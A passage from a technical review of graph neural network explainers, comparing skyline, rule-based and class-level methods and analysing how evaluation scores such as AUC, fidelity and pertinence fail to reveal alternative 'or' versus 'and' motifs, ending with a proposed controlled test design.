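3. It keeps a resulting subgraph as a candidate if the subgraph gives the same prediction alone, or if removing it from the graph changes the prediction.
4. It adds a candidate that no earlier one dominates, up to a small tolerance, until the set has k members. After that, it swaps the candidate for the weakest member only if this raises the number of dominated subgraphs by a factor of at least 1 + 1/k.

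With k = 2, for example, the algorithm changes a pair that dominates four subgraphs only if the new pair would dominate at least six. Qiu and colleagues proved that the final set dominates at least a quarter as many subgraphs as the best possible set. This guarantee covers only the subgraphs that the algorithm has examined.

They illustrate the idea with a Bitcoin network in which a GNN has labelled an address "illicit". The skyline contains three subgraphs. One shows a peel chain, which launders a large sum through a long series of small transfers. Another shows a spindle, in which many shadow addresses pass small amounts along long paths to one destination. The third combines both patterns. An investigator who saw only the peel chain might never look for the spindle. Their experiments do not include a Bitcoin dataset.

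The definition doesn't ensure that the subgraphs will show different reasons. In the earlier example of the rule "A or B", if A has three edges and B has five, the two motifs tie on the first two measures because either is enough for the label. But A is smaller, so it dominates B, and B can't appear by itself.

If A and B are the same size, they tie on all three measures and dominate the same subgraphs. Adding B to a set that already contains A doesn't increase the number of dominated subgraphs, so nothing in the method favors showing both.

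A larger connected subgraph that contains both motifs can stay in the skyline, since removing it does change the prediction. A careful user could compare it with A and infer that something else matters too. Qiu and colleagues also offer a version that rewards sets for covering more nodes and for including subgraphs with different embeddings. These rewards favor including B when the motifs tie.

In their experiments with k = 10 and a GCN on Cora, a citation network, the skyline method's average score across the three measures was 1.34 times GNNExplainer's and 1.51 times PGExplainer's. The method was also about twice as fast as GNNExplainer and over four times as fast as PGExplainer, including training time. The scores use the same measures that the skyline method optimises, and they don't test whether the subgraphs represent separate reasons.

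One case suggests that returning several parts sometimes keeps information that a single subgraph loses. A GNN had classified an Amazon product as "PC Gaming". GNNExplainer's subgraph showed only that customers bought it together with computer components. The diversified skyline contained two patterns, one linking the product to components and monitors and the other linking it to accessories and laptops.

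### Rules for a whole class

A class-level explanation describes how a GNN assigns a label across many graphs, so it can use "or" to list alternative reasons for that label. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) introduced GLGExplainer, the first method to describe a class with any combination of "and", "or" and "not". It takes explanations of individual predictions, groups similar ones into concepts, and learns a formula that predicts the GNN's output from these concepts. A motif that the original explanations always leave out can't become a concept, so the formula can have the same collapse loss as those explanations.

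A formula can also look accurate and still be useless to a reader. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined GraphTrail, an earlier method that also produces rules over learned concepts. GraphTrail's rules had a fidelity score of 66% on mutagenicity data, but that score applied to the abstract concepts. When GraphTrail translated the concepts into subgraphs for the user, none were chemically valid.

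LogicXGNN builds its rules from structures that occur in the data:

1. It records the shape of the graph around each node, as far as the GNN can reach.
2. It fits a decision tree to the graph embeddings. The tree identifies a few numbers in the embedding, with a threshold for each, that are enough to predict the GNN's label.
3. It checks which of these thresholds each node's own embedding reaches. Each combination of shape and thresholds becomes a property, and a graph has the property if at least one of its nodes does.
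4. A second decision tree predicts the GNN's label from these properties. Each path through the tree is an "and" of conditions, and all the paths to one label form an "or".
5. Further trees translate the properties into input features, such as atom types.

In a small example with five graphs, the result was a rule that a person can check directly. The rule labels a graph 1 if some node has exactly two edges, and 0 otherwise.

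Geng and colleagues measure how often the rules agree with the GNN after this translation, using the structures the user sees. On this measure, LogicXGNN beat earlier methods by more than 20% on average. It also ran 10 to 100 times faster.

Such rules can distinguish "A or B" from "A and B", but they record only whether a property is present, so two nitro groups with the same surroundings count as one. The rules also depend on the available graphs. If B never occurs without A in those graphs, the rules "A" and "A or B" give the same result on every graph, so a decision tree can leave out B without losing accuracy.

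The length of a rule also depends on its logical form. The earlier rule that required at least one part from each of twenty pairs is short when written as an "and" of "ors". LogicXGNN writes its rules as an "or" of "ands", so it would need more than a million clauses to express the same rule.

Other class-level methods rank subgraphs instead of writing rules. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced GraphOracle, a self-interpretable network that learns how strongly each class depends on each of a set of subgraphs. Liu, Ma and colleagues also tested ProtGNN and PGIB, two earlier networks that learn typical subgraphs for each class. Masking the subgraphs these networks weighted most heavily had little effect on their predictions, so the subgraphs were poor explanations of the class. GraphOracle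 did better on this test. Its ranking could place both NO₂ and NH₂ high for mutagenic molecules, but like an edge mask, it wouldn't show whether either group is enough on its own.

### What the separate parts cost

Once trained, K-FactExplainer needs about 6 milliseconds to explain a molecule from MUTAG with 60 factors. MAGE needs no training, but it averaged 4.9 seconds per molecule on Mutagenic, roughly 800 times as long. The two times come from different set-ups, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Bui and colleagues give these averages for one explanation:

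| Explainer | House or grid, seconds | House or grid, GNN runs | Mutagenic, seconds | Mutagenic, GNN runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 81.4 | 350,000 | 63.6 | 258,000 |
| SAME | 41.3 | 217,000 | 6.1 | 27,000 |
| MAGE | 9.4 | 15,000 | 4.9 | 3,000 |

MAGE needs less computation than the other two partly because it computes its interactions once and then searches without running the GNN again. Measuring interactions among three nodes instead of two raised its F1 score (overlap with the correct nodes) on BA-2motifs from 0.86 to 0.96, but it also raised the time per graph from about 5 seconds to 57.

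The number of model runs GraphSHAP-IQ needs depends mainly on how many nodes each node can reach through the GNN's layers. On mutagenicity data, it needed about 100,000 times fewer runs than trying every combination of nodes for a one-layer GNN, but only about 100 times fewer for a three-layer one. In a dense graph, where a few steps reach almost every node, most of this reduction disappears.

Extracting class-level rules can take a long time, although it only has to be done once for each GNN. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the rules of LOGIX-GIN, another method whose rules take the form of an "or" of "ands". A deeper network might have performed better, but extracting its rules took more than ten hours on a powerful graphics card, so the researchers kept to the recommended two layers. They then had to remove trivial patterns by hand, such as empty graphs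 and disconnected atoms, before they found meaningful ones such as rings of six carbons.

The output also takes effort to read. A molecule with 30 atoms has 435 pairs of atoms, so even a complete list of pairwise interactions is too long to read. Grouping the atoms into three motifs would leave only three pairs. Qiu and colleagues found that MOExp, an earlier explainer that balances two measures, could return about 200 subgraphs for one prediction, so they limit the number to k. In LogicXGNN, the user can shorten the rules by limiting the depth of the decision tree, but a shallower tree may leave out a motif that only a few graphs contain.

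## How can a test show that an explanation has lost something?

Published tests of explainers use different scores, which favour different outputs. An explainer that merges two motifs can do better than others on one score and worse on another, so the result depends partly on which score the test uses.

### What each score rewards

Suppose a graph contains motifs A and B, with five edges each, and 20 other edges. The edge AUC counts all ten motif edges as correct, while Huang and colleagues' coverage rate counts only those of the five top-ranked edges that belong to the best-covered motif.

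| Edges the explainer ranks highest | Edge AUC | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|
| all ten motif edges, tied | 1 | 0.64 on average |
| A first, then B | 1 | 1 |
| only A | 0.75 | 1 |
| three edges of A and two of B | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The AUC is higher for the union of both motifs than for A alone, even if A is enough for the label. It is also the same for A as for a mixture that contains neither motif whole. The coverage rate distinguishes those two, but it doesn't penalise an explainer that never shows B. In the first row, the coverage rate depends on how ties are randomly broken.

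A union mask can score 1 even on AMI, which rewards keeping the motifs apart, if each connected piece of the mask counts as a separate motif, as in the tests of MAGE. None of the three scores depends on whether the rule is "A or B" or "A and B".

The AUC is even less informative when other edges greatly outnumber the motif's. Suppose a house motif has six edges, the graph has 300 others, and an explainer ranks six of those others above every house edge. Each house edge then ranks above 294 of the 300 others, so the AUC is 0.98, although none of the top six edges belongs to the house.

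Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues found a similar gap in practice in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021). For the nodes at the "shoulders" of the houses in BA-Shapes, GNNExplainer had an AUC of 0.98, but its area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when irrelevant edges rank near the top, was only 0.51.

They also criticised the practice of setting the cutoff from the size of the planted motif. For shoulder nodes, GNNExplainer's explanations contained 51% of the motif when limited to six edges and 82% when limited to 20. Cutting a mask down can also change the prediction it is meant to explain, as happened with 19% of GNNExplainer's explanations and 18% of PGExplainer's on BA-Shapes.

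### Removing one motif, then both

Fidelity needs no planted motif, because it measures how the GNN's output changes. A good explanation has a high fidelity plus (the output changes a lot when the explanation is removed) and a low fidelity minus (the output changes little when the explanation is kept alone). For a graph with both motifs and an ideal classifier, the scores are:

| Explanation | Rule | Fidelity plus | Fidelity minus |
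|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | "A or B" | 1 | 0 |
| A and B together | "A and B" | 1 | 0 |
| A | "A or B" | 0 | 0 |
| A | "A and B" | 1 | 1 |

The union of A and B gets perfect fidelity scores under both the "or" rule and the "and" rule, so those scores can't show which rule the classifier follows. Scoring A separately can, because A is enough but not needed under "or", and needed but not enough under "and". For the classifier that adds 2 for A and 1 for B, the output is 3 when only the union is kept and 0 when it is removed. The corresponding outputs are 2 and 1 for A, and 1 and 2 for B.

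Combining the two kinds of fidelity into one number can hide the difference again. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) uses a harmonic mean, after replacing fidelity minus with 1 minus its value so that higher is better. The two parts for A are then 0 and 1 under "or", and 1 and 0 under "and". The paper adds 0.01 to each part to avoid dividing by zero, and the harmonic mean is about 0.02 in both cases.

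*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) measures sufficiency and necessity separately, but holds that a good explanation should have both. When a graph contains both A and B, and either is enough for the label, A alone fails that standard and the union of A and B meets it, although A is a complete reason for the label.

The result also depends on how a test samples the rest of the graph. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) measures necessity on subgraphs that leave out nodes of the explanation. If B has five nodes and every selection of the remaining nodes is equally likely, all of B is present in only 1 of 32 samples. Under "or", the label therefore changes in 97% of samples and A appears almost necessary, even though removing only A would never change the label. The matching sufficiency test does distinguish the rules, since A keeps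 the label in every sample under "or" and in about 3% under "and".

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer drew attention to this redundancy in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). According to Chaszczewicz's account in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they argue that removing either of two alternative motifs leaves the output unchanged, so a removal test wrongly suggests that the motif doesn't matter. The measurement is correct, but it shows only that the output doesn't need that motif while the other is present. A redundant motif and an irrelevant piece of the graph both have a fidelity plus of 0. Keeping each alone distinguishes them, because only the motif preserves the label. Removing both motifs shows that the label needs at least one.

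### The planted motif may not be the reason

Faber and colleagues recommended synthetic graphs with known explanations instead of removal tests, but warned that a GNN may not use those explanations. If motif A marks one class and motif B the other, the GNN might detect only motif B and predict the other class by default. No explainer could then find motif A, because the GNN doesn't use it. The GNN might also need only part of a motif.

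Himmelhuber and colleagues showed the second problem in a three-layer GCN trained on BA-Shapes. For shoulder nodes, the square or the triangle inside the house was usually enough for the correct prediction, with about as much certainty as the whole house. So a benchmark with one planted motif can still have alternative sufficient explanations. An explainer that returned just the square would get an AUC of 0.83 against the full house, although it had found a smaller sufficient explanation. They propose running the trained GNN on several candidate fragments and using the best one as the correct answer. This tests each fragment only on its own, so it doesn't establish that the fragment stays sufficient when other parts of the graph are added back.

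Some networks classify graphs without using the planted shapes. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, showed that the average number of neighbours per node is enough to solve BA-2motifs perfectly. A house has one more edge than a five-node ring, which raises the average in a 25-node graph from 2 to 2.08. The same shortcut solves GridHouse, an "and" task in which positive graphs contain both a grid and a house.

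All three types of trained network had perfect accuracy. On GridHouse, the explanations for one of them, GESN, had an AUC of 0.696 against the planted motifs but 1.0 against the nodes with more than three neighbours. For GC, a convolutional network, the same explainer scored 0.953 against the motifs and 0.900 against those nodes. GESN's low score against the motifs is little evidence of how good the explainer is, since the network had probably learned a different rule.

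### Do networks trained on mutagenicity data use NO₂ and NH₂?

The evidence is fairly good for NO₂ and thin for NH₂. *XGNN* (2020) generates graphs that a classifier labels with high confidence. For the mutagenic class of MUTAG, these graphs often contained carbon rings and NO₂. Wang and Shen used a similar approach on a GCN with 95% test accuracy, and their example for the mutagenic class contained five NO₂ groups. Their example for the other class had no oxygen and no distinctive pattern, yet the GCN assigned it to that class with probability 1. The network therefore seems to predict "not mutagenic" by default, as in the problem Faber and colleagues described.

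However, generated graphs can mislead. When Wang and Shen dropped the term that keeps them similar to real molecules, the generated graphs scored much higher for "mutagenic" even though they contained no NO₂. The GCN responds to NO₂, but also to patterns that no real molecule would have.

Explanations of individual molecules point to more than two groups. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) found that a model trained on the larger Mutagenicity dataset attended to a nitro group in one molecule, an amino group in another and two bromine atoms in a third. Chemists associate bromine with mutagenicity, though it isn't part of the usual correct answer. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) found NO₂ in one mutagenic molecule and an OH group on an aromatic ring in another. These are selected examples, so they don't show how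 often a network relies on each group.

According to *A systematic investigation of molecular encoding methods for drug property predictions* (2026), a ring supports the activity of nitro and aromatic amine groups but is not itself a warning sign of mutagenicity. A classifier that had learned this might follow the rule "a ring, and either NO₂ or NH₂". In a molecule with one ring and both groups, removing the ring would change the label, but removing either group alone would not. A removal test would therefore identify only the ring and miss both groups that chemists care about.

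*GInX-Eval* (2023) tests the annotated motifs themselves by removing edges from the graphs and retraining the network. Removing the annotated edges clearly reduced accuracy, so they carry useful information. But on every dataset with annotations except Benzene, removing random edges reduced accuracy about as much, partly because random selections include some annotated edges.

A direct test would take molecules with both NO₂ and NH₂ and measure the GNN's output with NO₂ removed, with NH₂ removed and with both removed. None of these studies reports that comparison. Without it, a high AUC on MUTAG is stronger evidence that an explanation matches a chemical annotation than that it matches the GNN's rule.

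### Benchmarks with more than one right answer

GraphXAI, a benchmark that Agarwal, Queen and colleagues released in 2023, includes molecules with several possible explanations. *NICE* (2026) describes two of the benchmark's datasets. In Benzene, a molecule is positive if it contains at least one benzene ring, and each separate ring counts as a valid explanation. In Alkane-Carbonyl, a positive molecule needs both an unbranched carbon chain and a carbonyl group (C=O), and the correct explanation is their union. The two datasets are therefore natural examples of "or" and "and", respectively.

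The list of accepted answers decides which output wins. One common score divides the number of edges that the explanation shares with the correct answer by the number that appear in either. For a molecule with two separate six-edge rings, the scores would be:

| Explanation | Either ring accepted, best match counts | Only the union accepted |
|---|---|---|
| one ring | 1 | 0.5 |
| both rings in one mask | 0.5 | 1 |

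Accepting either ring is fairer to an explainer that gives one sufficient reason, but the score then can't show that the second ring is missing. To show that, the score must measure how many of the accepted rings the explainer found.

Test designers often remove cases with more than one valid explanation. Chaszczewicz notes that Agarwal and colleagues modified their three real-world datasets to make explanations unique. Similarly, when He, Rafiey and colleagues used the infection benchmark from Faber's group, in which a GNN predicts how far a node is from the nearest infected one, they tested only nodes with a single shortest path from an infected node, to avoid ambiguity. This simplifies grading but excludes the cases where a single subgraph could hide an alternative explanation.

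Rankings also differ within GraphXAI. As Chaszczewicz reports, SubgraphX did best on its synthetic graphs, while gradient methods led on its real molecules.

### When the altered graph looks unfamiliar

Removing part of a graph may change a GNN's output even if that part was irrelevant, because the GNN can make errors on the remaining graph, just as it can on a fragment.

Retraining, as in *GInX-Eval*, avoids this problem by letting the network learn from the altered graphs. But the retrained network may use evidence that the original did not. Retraining also doesn't solve the redundancy problem, since a graph that has lost A may still contain B. Other methods keep the original task and either randomise the removal or fine-tune the network on altered graphs.

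*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes deleting an edge from silencing the message that passes along it. Suppose a GNN averages the messages from each atom's neighbours. In a nitro group, the nitrogen has three neighbours, two oxygens and a carbon. Deleting both nitrogen–oxygen bonds raises the weight of the carbon's message to 1, whereas if the two oxygen messages are silenced, it stays at 1/3 because the GNN still divides by three.

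For GIN, which adds messages without rescaling them, both operations provably give the same output. For GCNs and networks with attention, the choice of operation can change the outcome of a comparison. Di Mauro and colleagues built one edge ranking for each operation and tested each ranking with both operations. In 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and network, the rankings' relative scores depended on the operation used in the test. In nine, each ranking did better when tested with the operation used to build it.

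They recommend stating which operation a test uses, which output it measures, which class it follows, and whether it removes a whole bond or only one direction of it. The choice of output matters especially for alternative motifs, because a difference between "or" and "and" can be visible in labels or probabilities but not in raw scores.

### Scores that need no correct answer

Nerini and colleagues proposed three measures that compare an explanation only with the model's behaviour, alongside running time.

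- Stability is the similarity between repeated explanations of the same input.
- Effective compactness is the number of edges, taken in order of importance, that the test must remove to change the prediction. Lower is better.
- Pertinence is the share of those removals after which the output has fallen further than it would with a random order. A value near 0.5 usually means that the explanation is no better than random.

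For edges in node classification, Integrated Gradients had a pertinence of 0.87 and GNNExplainer had 0.54. Nerini and colleagues left out PGExplainer and SubgraphX because they didn't meet the selection criteria, which included handling every type of task and having an open-source licence.

These measures can give a good ranking poor scores when a graph has alternative motifs. Suppose the earlier graph has 30 edges, an ideal classifier needs a motif to be complete, and a ranking puts all of A first, then B. Under "and", removing the first edge changes the label, so effective compactness is 1. Pertinence is 0.67, because a random first edge misses both motifs two times out of three. Under "or", the first five removals leave the label unchanged and the sixth breaks B, so effective compactness is 6. Pertinence is at most 1/6 because ties count as failures, even though the ranking places every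 motif edge above every other edge.

Alternating between A and B would lower effective compactness under "or" to 2, so a ranking that breaks both motifs quickly scores better than one that shows either motif whole. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) reports a similar conflict on mutagenic molecules. One explainer changed the prediction by altering a single edge, and another had to alter three. The first scored better on size, but chemists preferred the second because it removed the whole NO₂ group.

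An explainer that picks motif A or B by a coin flip would score lower on stability than one that always shows A. With equal weights on the five edges of the chosen motif, two explanations score 1 if they match and 0.29 if they differ, so the coin-flip explainer averages 0.65. The explainer that always shows A scores 1 and looks more reliable, although it never shows B.

The sufficiency test of Azzolin and colleagues and the self-consistency check of Tai and colleagues both fail to detect a missing alternative. The self-consistency check fails because an ideal explainer that has returned A will return A again. *BAGEL* (2022) points out that the full input is always a faithful explanation, so any such test also has to limit the explanation's size.

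*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses explanations to guide the training of a network and measures how well the network performs on unfamiliar graphs. If the explanations always omitted B, a network trained with them should fail on graphs containing only B. An explainer that omits B only when A is present could still pass, because the network would learn about B from other graphs.

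### A test of the single-subgraph claim

In their work on self-interpretable networks, Azzolin and colleagues require only that explanations of two different classifiers differ on at least one graph where the classifiers give the same label. The classifiers "A or B" and "A and B" give the same label to every graph that contains both motifs, so these graphs are a direct test of what a single subgraph loses.

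1. **Build matched graphs.** Attach two houses to a random background with nodes of mixed colours. An all-red house is motif A and an all-blue house is motif B. Where a motif is absent, a green house takes its place, so every graph has the same number of edges and the shortcut found by Fontanesi and colleagues doesn't work.
2. **Train networks with known rules.** Train ten GINs on each of "or", "and" and the sum, using the same graphs. Include houses of mixed colours so that a red corner isn't enough. Keep only networks that give the right output for all four combinations of motifs, and use the fragment search of Himmelhuber and colleagues to check that they need the whole house.
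3. **Give every explainer the same budget.** Test each one at 3, 6, 12 and 18 edges. Two parts of six edges compete with one subgraph of twelve.
4. **Tune the baselines equally.** Allow the same number of tuning runs for each explainer, on separate graphs and without using the planted motifs.
5. **Remove the parts one at a time.** Recolour the first part green, then the second, then both, and record the GNN's output each time.

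Recolouring a whole motif produces a graph like those the GNN was trained on, but deleting it would not. The outputs for the unchanged graph and the three changed ones should be 1, 1, 1, 0 under "or" and 1, 0, 0, 0 under "and". For the sum, they should be 3, 1, 2, 0 if the first part is A.

These outputs alone aren't enough for an explanation to pass. An explainer that returned one red edge and one blue edge as two parts would get the same results, because recolouring either edge breaks a house. So the test must also measure how much of its motif each part contains.

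The baselines should include plain gradients, PGExplainer, K-FactExplainer with one factor, an equally weighted average of several PGExplainers, and MAGE, which would represent the methods that return separate parts. An even simpler baseline keeps every edge with a positive gradient. He, Rafiey and colleagues found that on one simple task this baseline's masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with GNNExplainer's, where 1 means the masks are proportional.

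Researchers should also test a single mask by splitting it into connected pieces and recolouring those pieces in the same way. If the pieces are the two houses and give the right outputs, the mask has kept both motifs and lost only the relation between them. A few extra runs of the GNN recover that relation, so several factors would add nothing in this test. If K-FactExplainer's separate factors pass but its averaged mask fails, the averaging caused the failure. If an explainer returns only A, recolouring A leaves the "or" output at 1, which shows that some other evidence supports the label but not where it is.

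Varying the distance between the houses would also test locality loss. Di Mauro and colleagues built graphs with two houses at a controlled distance, for a task where the label depends on that distance. GIN's accuracy rose from 0.62 with two layers to 1.00 with five, so the distance controls how far information has to travel. If Theorem 2 describes real training, a learned gate's advantage in choosing one motif should appear mainly when the houses are out of each other's reach.

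The comparison should treat each trained network as one observation, since even a thousand explanations from the same network are all affected by that network's quirks. Verma and colleagues took similar care, comparing explainers at equal edge budgets and measuring how much results varied between random seeds. Their method beat SubgraphX on MUTAG by more than this variation, but they called its advantage on PROTEINS, a set of protein graphs, only suggestive.

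The Benzene and Alkane-Carbonyl datasets could then extend the test to molecules. The GNNs would first have to pass the same check on all combinations of the relevant groups, because a correct chemical label doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the chemical rule.
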